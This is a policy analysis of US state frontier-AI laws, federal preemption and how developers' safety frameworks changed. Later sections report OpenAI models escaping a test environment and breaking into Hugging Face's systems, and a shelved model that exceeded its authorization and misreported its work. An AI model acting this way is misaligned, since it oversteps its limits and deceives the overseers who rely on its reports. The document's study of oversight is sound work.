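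Her results on safety are mixed. From 1987 to 1998, injuries that kept people from their normal work were about 7% to 15% more common in states with their own programs. But deaths, excluding those in vehicles, were about 14% to 18% less common in those states between 1992 and 1998. Companies facing heavier federal fines may have underreported injuries, which is harder to do with deaths, or each style of enforcement may be better at preventing different accidents. States also chose whether to run a program, so other differences between them might explain part of the results.

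The record suggests that a federal AI floor would lead a few states to demand more, while most would copy it or do nothing. California's stricter rules do little for workers in Indiana, but one or two strict states might be enough to change what every major frontier AI developer does. Barring states from demanding more could therefore make a large difference, even if most of them would never have done so.

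### What the federal proposals would leave to the states

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have been a ceiling without a floor, since it blocked state requirements without creating federal ones. Most proposals in 2026 offered some federal requirements in exchange:

| Proposal | What it would require | What states could still do |
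|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Compliance with a national standard | Not exceed that standard |
| House draft, June | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Not regulate AI development for three years |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, August | Safety frameworks that meet federal standards, with government examinations | Require more |
| Senate draft, September | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models | Less, because it would override state AI laws |

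The House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws related to AI development. That would presumably include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but might leave in place many rules on how companies use AI.

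House Democrats rejected the draft within hours despite its bipartisan sponsors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Still, the draft offered more than a nationwide SB 53 would, because it required audits, which California doesn't. If Congress had enacted it for 2027 through 2029, it would probably have blocked the first Illinois audits, due in 2028, but developers would have faced federal audits twice as often as Illinois requires.

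The Senate draft would offer states more in exchange for losing their laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care and a power to stop releases, and none of the three state frontier laws contains either. Whether the exchange would be worthwhile depends on how courts and officials used these powers, since an unenforced duty of care would be a poor replacement for Illinois's audits.

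*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a way to reduce duplication without setting a ceiling. Complying with a federal requirement would satisfy a state one if the federal requirement covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. For example, a federal duty to report incidents within 72 hours would satisfy both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline, while a 15-day federal deadline would satisfy only California's.

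This would spare developers from proving the same thing several times, but they would still have to meet any stricter state rule. Someone would also have to decide whether a federal duty was "at least as protective", which is easy for deadlines but much harder for audits. The blueprint gives companies no immunity from lawsuits, so it avoids the result in *Riegel*.

ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also each published a blueprint for federal legislation. But Congress had enacted no federal standard by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the election to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

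### A weak national rule or a patchwork?

ARI warned in November 2025 against making SB 53 the federal standard. It objected that the law lacks systematic verification, a required level of safety, and a way to respond to emergencies. ARI also argued that a weak rule would be harder to fix at the federal level, because states like California pass hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree it should.

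Later events support part of this warning. If Congress had made SB 53 a national ceiling that November, New York couldn't have required incident reports within 72 hours and Illinois couldn't have required independent audits. But New York removed its proposed ban on releasing unreasonably risky models even though no federal law forced it to.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues the opposite case in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework for frontier AI. He says a federal law must preempt state law to be useful, because experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. Workplace safety law offers some support for this. California and Washington require safety programs with different names and contents, and the National Law Review notes that such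 differences can be tricky for employers that operate in several states.

The frontier laws don't yet impose much of this burden, because they are similar enough that a developer can usually comply with all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. The problem would be more serious if states made incompatible demands, such as different formats for the same report or public disclosure of something another state wanted kept secret.

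The cost of paperwork would also grow with the number of states. If each state's paperwork hypothetically cost a developer $1 million a year, 50 different laws would cost $50 million. That is 10% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but only 0.25% for one with $20 billion. A large patchwork of state laws could therefore hurt smaller developers more than the leaders, and some of the money might otherwise have paid for safety research.

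Neither side seems to have measured the effect on safety. Supporters of preemption would need to show that separate state laws use up effort that developers would otherwise spend on reducing risk. Opponents would need to show that stricter state rules, such as the Illinois audits, make models safer, which nobody can test before the audits begin. On present evidence, a ceiling is hard to justify as a response to three similar laws, though 20 dissimilar laws would be a better reason for one.

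### Does a first law delay a stronger one?

Even without preemption, a weak law could prevent a stronger one. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, and companies that have adapted to the first law can defend it as a reasonable compromise. But a first law can make the next one easier. It creates officials who know the subject and incident reports that may reveal gaps, and companies can extend their existing systems at lower cost. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its key definitions every year.

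The state record so far supports both possibilities. New York is the best evidence that a first law can hold back a stronger one. Its legislature passed the tougher version of RAISE in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Opponents could then point to an alternative that was already law in the state where several leading developers are based. But Governor Hochul might have insisted on a weaker bill anyway. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows that a strong bill can fail even when no weaker law exists.

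Illinois's law suggests that states can also build on a template. Its legislators could focus on audits because they didn't have to design the rest of the law. But the later laws mostly strengthened disclosure and checking, and still set no required level of safety. A minimum thus seems to make disclosure and checking easier to strengthen, but to do little to help states take the more demanding step of requiring a level of safety. Three states in about a year are a very small sample, though.

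If a first federal law did delay a second, the harm would depend on what states could do in the meantime. Under a floor, they could continue to experiment. Under a permanent ceiling, the original standard would stay in force until Congress changed it, and developers that liked it would only have to block a new law. The House draft's three-year limit would reverse this advantage, because states would regain their powers unless Congress acted. Developers that wanted a single national rule would then have a reason to support a new federal law, and might have to accept a stricter one to get it.

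## When the law enforces what companies promise

Under California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws modeled on it, large frontier developers set part of the legal minimum themselves. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalize the developer for violating it.

Two developers can therefore have very different duties under the same statute. A developer that promises outside testers twenty days with every new model must by law provide them, while one that writes that it may consult outside experts where appropriate can skip outside testing altogether. The law is stricter for the developer that promised more, which is odd for a minimum and may give developers a reason to promise less.

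### Why a lawyer might blur the promise

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise those twenty days. In nine releases out of ten, keeping the promise costs almost nothing. In the tenth, a rival is about to launch and waiting would cost $30 million. If a breach costs $10 million in fines, legal fees and bad publicity, the developer will break the promise in the tenth release, so the promise costs an average of about $1 million per release. A cautious lawyer will recommend vaguer wording unless customers, staff and officials value the promise at more than that.

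Heavier fines make companies more likely to keep existing promises, but they also make new promises less attractive unless the law specifies what companies have to promise. If a breach cost $100 million, the developer would keep its promise even in the tenth release, but the promise would then cost an average of $3 million per release.

The opposite incentive applies to promises that a company has already published. Before SB 53, a developer could change its framework without telling anyone. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's March 2025 replacement narrowed the whole framework to exclude models that merely matched the most capable existing ones. SB 53 would now require Meta to explain a change like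 that. Anthropic says the law will stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition intensifies.

### What SB 53 does about vagueness

Large developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. The framework must address all ten topics listed in the act, so a developer can't leave out an awkward subject.

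But the act only requires the developer to describe how it approaches each subject. "We use outside assessors when we judge it useful" describes an approach to outside assessment. The attorney general could argue that such an empty answer doesn't comply, but the act sets no standard of detail to support that argument. New York's officials will have a better case from January 2027, because their state's law requires developers to describe practices "in detail". *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing its law.

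Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", a term the act doesn't define, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. This prevents secret changes to the document, but developers can explain why they changed it without listing everything that changed.

Zhu examined eight revisions for which the developer had published some explanation, and found 392 material changes to individual commitments. The explanations omitted 30% of these changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject without making clear what had changed or in which direction. For example, Google DeepMind used to define one threshold partly by a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In September 2025 it removed the number, and its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". Zhu therefore proposes that developers list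 every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It prohibits all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, which seems broad enough to include a voluntary safety policy. A company could therefore break the law by publishing a policy it had no intention of following, even if the policy wasn't its official framework. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The law does little about vague promises, which are rarely false because they don't commit the company to anything specific.

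### Keep the promise, break it or rewrite it

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Suppose such a company has promised outside testers twenty days but wants to release its model after five. If the delay costs it 1% of its revenue over the remaining fifteen days, keeping the promise costs about $8.2 million, while breaking it costs at most $1 million in fines if a court counts one violation. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long or repeated breach could cost several times as much. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the same delay costs only about $205,000, so the fine deters the smallest of the large developers more than it deters the leaders.

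The company's cheapest option is to rewrite the promise. It can change "twenty days" to "five days", release the model, and publish the new framework with its reasons within thirty days. It would face some embarrassment but no fine. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, summarized the duty as adopting a voluntary plan and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

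Both incentives are weaker because companies can easily rewrite their promises. A promise that a company can withdraw at any time creates little legal exposure, so the company's lawyers have only a modest reason to make it vague. Because the company can withdraw it, outsiders can't rely on it much more than on a voluntary promise. SB 53 mostly penalizes companies that depart from the text without amending it first.

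### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had set out how it would manage extreme risks. Anthropic could have submitted that policy as its legal framework, but it kept the policy voluntary and wrote a new document that would be enforceable by law.

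The two documents treat several subjects differently:

| Subject | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Frontier Compliance Framework (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation |
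| What follows when a model crosses a threshold | Required security and deployment safeguards | A higher risk tier, but no binding mitigations, according to the Midas Project |
| Security checks | Until February 2026, plans for sample audits of security controls and tests by renowned outside experts | Regular tests and independent review of security controls |
| Explanation of changes | Marked-up comparison for five of eight revisions | Changelog with reasons within thirty days of a material update |

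(The risks are those that Anthropic listed in July 2026. The entries on security and revisions come from Zhu.)

Gallagher, presenting the Midas Project's case, calls the binding document "significantly thinner". She argues that Anthropic's enforceable commitments are vague and discretionary, and that nobody can enforce its detailed ones. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied, because the company designed the document to be easy to comply with. She also expects other developers to follow if the one with the strongest reputation for safety responds to the law by minimizing its commitments.

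The security entries support her. Both documents provide for independent checks, but the older policy described what an audit should include, so an outsider could have asked whether Anthropic had sampled its controls. It would be harder to show that the company had failed to test them "regularly". (The older wording was itself somewhat hedged, since it committed Anthropic to develop plans and described what it expected them to contain.)

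The binding document, however, covers a wider range of risks, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in the voluntary policy. Harmful manipulation isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it is on the EU Code of Practice's list, and Anthropic uses the binding document for other regulatory requirements as well as California's. Regulation seems here to have widened what the company commits to assess.

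Anthropic says it separates the two documents because they have different purposes. The framework shows how it complies with the law, while the policy sets out what it considers best practice, which may exceed the legal requirements or differ from them. The policy also provides for externally reviewed reports on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. The defense is reasonable, because if the law had applied to everything Anthropic published, its lawyers would have had a reason to make the more ambitious document vague too. A company that can keep its voluntary goals separate may be willing to set higher ones.

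The division also means that SB 53 can't hold Anthropic to its most demanding promises. Two months after publishing the binding framework, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic could have done this even if the policy had been its legal framework, because SB 53 would have required only a published justification, and Anthropic explained the change at length anyway. The division matters more before a company revises a promise, because the state can fine the company for breaking the binding framework but not merely for breaking the voluntary policy.

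Anthropic has also revised the binding document often. In March 2026 it changed the risk tiers in all four categories. In June it changed two thresholds, including the one for automated research, which it changed again in July to match its voluntary policy. Anthropic thus revises its legal minimum when its voluntary views change. Zhu found that the company had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document, so readers can see Anthropic's description of the changes but can't check whether the thresholds became stricter or looser.

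### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's main safety document is its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the framework led to a public accusation that OpenAI had broken that law.

The model concerned, GPT-5.3-Codex, writes software and carries out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first launch the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities that matter in practice. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied "the associated safeguards" as a precaution.

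Some safeguards for High models keep criminals from misusing them. The dispute was about others, which guard against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, although its framework required them. Gallagher adds that OpenAI announced the associated safeguards in the system card's introduction but acknowledged on a later page that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

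OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

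Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The framework may have been somewhat ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from before the dispute, interprets it much as the Midas Project does. The analysis says that safeguards against misalignment are "probably" required for a High cybersecurity model that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale. So the Midas Project's reading seems more natural, but there was already some uncertainty before the complaint.

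OpenAI treated the two uncertainties differently, which is harder to defend. It assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule that out. It couldn't definitively measure long-range autonomy either, but it relied on indirect tests and assumed the model lacked it. Perhaps the evidence on autonomy was more reassuring. Still, OpenAI decided what its own promise meant in a document it published alongside the model, when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient.

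SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to settle such a question before a release. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Outsiders, including other developers, therefore can't easily tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading or was still examining it. A court ruling could affect how every developer writes its safety framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Doing the same with safety frameworks would make vague wording riskier, while accepting any plausible reading would reward it.

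### A second framework, and a second dispute

In May 2026, OpenAI also separated its legal document from its main one, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designed the legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is the company's official framework under the California law and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

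The change may have altered which promises the state can enforce. In February, Nolan said the commitments that OpenAI had allegedly broken were legally binding. Two months after the new framework appeared, she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. If the Midas Project made the same complaint now, it would first have to show that the binding document contains the same promise.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought this met the older framework's definition of "Critical" capability. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

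OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical, and said it was conducting a review with outside advisers. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework made them Critical, but noted that the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which might require a more serious kind of vulnerability than the models had used. On the February dispute, he added that OpenAI could no longer easily argue that the models lacked long-range autonomy, because they had reportedly operated independently for days.

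In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, and said it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). This partly fulfilled what the framework had promised. The specific promise to halt may have helped by giving critics a standard to hold the company to, but a serious security failure would have been a good reason to pause even without that promise.

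### Did the frameworks become weaker?

If enforcement makes companies promise less, their frameworks should have become weaker around the time SB 53 took effect. Zhu's data allow a rough test. He traced individual commitments from one version of each framework to the next and classified every material change:

| Developer | Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
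| xAI | August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 to April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | February 2025 to April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

The first row is the most direct comparison, because xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with SB 53. Contrary to the objection, the text became slightly stronger when it became binding. Six months later, xAI weakened it considerably, including by dropping its numerical limit on dishonesty. Zhu found no published explanation of that revision. If xAI didn't publish one, it seems to have broken the rule on justifying material changes.

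Microsoft provides a small but unusually clear example of retreat to a legal minimum. Its first framework promised an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve the document. The 2026 version promises one at least every twelve months, and Microsoft explained that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU Code require a review at least once a year. The company had voluntarily promised twice the legal frequency, and it cited the law when it cut back. (It may still hold the discussion more often than it has to.)

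Meta's revision is harder to classify. The old version barred the release of high-risk models, while the new one allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Someone who wanted an absolute ban would call this a serious weakening. But Meta also added 57 commitments, and Google DeepMind's revision likewise contained more strengthening than weakening. The binding or newly revised texts are therefore not consistently weaker than the voluntary ones they replaced.

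Across all twelve revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. The share was slightly higher in revisions completed before 2026 (78%) than in later ones (72%), so the overall figure is not good evidence that the law caused a retreat. If additions are counted too, weakening made up about 57% of all changes before 2026 and 41% afterward. Much of that drop comes from Meta; without it, the later figure is 52%. Developers were evidently weakening their commitments before California could enforce them, for reasons that may include competition and a better understanding of which commitments were practical.

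These figures can't rule out an effect of the law. Companies knew SB 53 was coming, so some may have softened their texts before it took effect. The later group includes Anthropic's voluntary policy and a framework from Naver, a South Korean company, so not every document in it is binding. The counts also give every commitment equal weight, although dropping a promise to pause development matters far more than holding a meeting less often. AI models did most of the initial classification, and Zhu was the only human coder.

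Weaker wording also does not necessarily mean weaker safety work. A developer may delete a promise but continue the practice, or keep a promise without following it. Outsiders can rarely tell, because little information is public and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, no standardized external audits check whether developers follow their frameworks.

Illinois's yearly audits should make broken promises easier to detect from 2028. They will also make specific promises riskier for developers, because an auditor can tell whether a developer broke a promise to test for twenty days but not whether it broke a promise to test "as appropriate". A state that wants promises to be specific as well as honest will probably have to require some of the specifics itself.

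## What frontier developers do beyond the minimum

Safety frameworks record what developers have promised, but the claim that minimums become maximums is about what developers do. Testing it requires measuring safety work beyond the legal requirement, both before and after the rules took effect. The public record for frontier AI contains many promises, a handful of costly decisions, some report cards from outside groups, and very few figures on staffing or spending.

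### Promises from before the laws

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, that their own staff and outsiders would test new models for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended these commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

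The companies thus planned from the start to let the law replace their promises, without specifying that the law had to be as demanding. SB 53 is less demanding on this point, since it doesn't require developers to use outside assessors. Still, the clause has probably mattered little so far. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, so a company could hardly argue that the law replaces a promise to test for societal risks. Anthropic still listed outside evaluation among its methods in July 2026, half a year after the law took effect.

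Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below thresholds it had set in advance.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within days of the Paris deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework in August, six months late. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had promised a framework had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the eight that hadn't published one.

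Some of the published frameworks also omitted parts of the Seoul promise. All twelve described safeguards for models in use, but METR found that only nine set the promised conditions for halting a deployment and only eight set those for halting development.

California's law can't explain most of these gaps, because the deadline passed seven months before Newsom signed it. The gaps provide a baseline for the later comparison. They show how well companies kept voluntary commitments when only reputation enforced them, and they suggest that a company that broke a promise in 2026 might well have broken it without any law.

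### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind, and its third version is the most prominent case of a leading developer promising less after the laws began. Anthropic published it on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare it with the earlier versions:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
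|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required once models became capable enough | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place for chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Models that can do AI research | A written case that risks were acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | No such case, and one higher threshold |
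| Public reporting | Documents on each new model | Also Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic could relax its own if rivals lagged behind | It will try to match better ones if the cost is similar |

The Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They assess the overall risk and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safety work. It calls these goals "no hard commitments".

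Anthropic's promise to pause had always been weaker than many readers thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

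Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitments because it no longer rules out developing or deploying a model whose risks are too high. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed those commitments among the ones its policies were meant to serve.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

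### Did the law cause the retreat?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, 54 days before version 3.0 appeared. That timing is the main evidence that the law caused the change, but it is weak evidence.

If Anthropic had been retreating to the legal minimum, one would expect it to have dropped things for which the law sets a lower level, as Microsoft did when it halved the frequency of its reviews. But SB 53 has no rule about pausing and sets no level of security. Anthropic also kept safeguards that the law doesn't specify, and it started to publish its own judgment of whether its models are too dangerous. (Part of this may not be extra work. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports seem to contain broadly what SB 53 and the EU Code already require developers to send to regulators.)

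Anthropic's explanation counts against the objection, because on Anthropic's account the problem was that the minimum was too low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if rivals did less. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. A law that required every developer to meet the recommended level would therefore also raise Anthropic's own commitments.

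Anthropic's stated reasons deserve some suspicion, since a company has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals. But they are more credible because the second version of its policy had already tied its safeguards to its rivals' in 2024, before SB 53 existed. Williams and Freund accept the collective-action argument but point out that a company that believes this argument should push harder for strong regulation than Anthropic did. They add that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

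SB 53 may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic already had a separate document for legal compliance, so it could rewrite the voluntary one without legal consequences. A weak state law might also have made a strong federal one less likely, which would have made Karnofsky more pessimistic. Public evidence can't rule out either effect, but neither explains what Anthropic changed as well as competition does. Anthropic would probably have done much the same without the law.

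Whatever its cause, the change makes the other developers harder to study. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own. If several do so in the same year as the first state law, the law will appear to have caused a weakening that actually spread from one company to the next.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

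Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, so OpenAI presumably gave up something valuable by shelving it.

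Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stays within what it is authorized to do, and the other tested whether it properly reports what it has done.

No American statute sets a passing grade for either, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework demands more of the company's most capable models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published four weeks earlier, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. But since May, OpenAI's legally binding promises had been in a different document, so the state would have struggled to punish the company for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra unless that document contained a similar promise.

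The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release that the law would probably have allowed. It is weaker evidence of how developers would act on catastrophic risk. Business customers would quickly notice a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. OpenAI was also under scrutiny and facing a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The delay seems to have been short, since Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) covers the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

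OpenAI gave up more in its response to the break-in, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position and argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground.

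This is close to what Anthropic said in February. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, the company proposed safety standards that all developers would share. Two leading developers have therefore said that rivals' freedom to do less limits how much they do themselves. Neither named the legal minimum as the reason. (Shared standards would also slow their competitors, which gives both a less noble motive.)

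### Letting outsiders look

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, no American frontier law requires developers to let outsiders check their work. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its main procedures. But it requires an outside party to review a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

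Anthropic argues that broader review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to carry it out. Williams and Freund respond that Anthropic could encourage such organizations by committing to work with them. Until then, they point out, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The doubt seems reasonable, since a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants.

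OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on site in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four research organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover security, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and when the assessors may publish.

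### The White House accord

On September 29, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved its model, President Trump hosted the heads of the major AI companies. Six of the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a document that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

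The developers that signed the White House agreement committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, undergo independent audits, and have an independent board committee review their controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

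The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

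The leading developers were already doing some of what they pledged. Anthropic and OpenAI had people monitoring model safety long before they promised to form a team for it. Hiring auditors is a bigger step, because the companies will do it at least a year before Illinois requires an audit. Meta also signed the pledge, which nobody enforces, although it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

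The accord may also be a substitute for law. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse and Trump opposes federal legislation. A company that expects a strict law can have good reason to volunteer for something milder if that makes the law seem unnecessary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. If companies volunteer to head off a law, their voluntary effort could fall once Congress passes one or clearly won't. A fall after a new statute would look like crowding out, even though companies had made the effort only because of the threat of a law.

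### How much of this is voluntary?

| Conduct | Do the American state laws require it? | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Partly, since the state already receives summaries of some risks | Similar reports under the EU Code; its own policy |
| Yearly outside review under Anthropic's policy | No | Reputation with staff, customers and officials |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Customers, the July break-in, its own policy |
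| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | The EU Code's rule on outside evaluators; the accord |
| The accord's auditors | Not before 2028, and then only in Illinois | Pressure from the White House; avoiding a stricter law |

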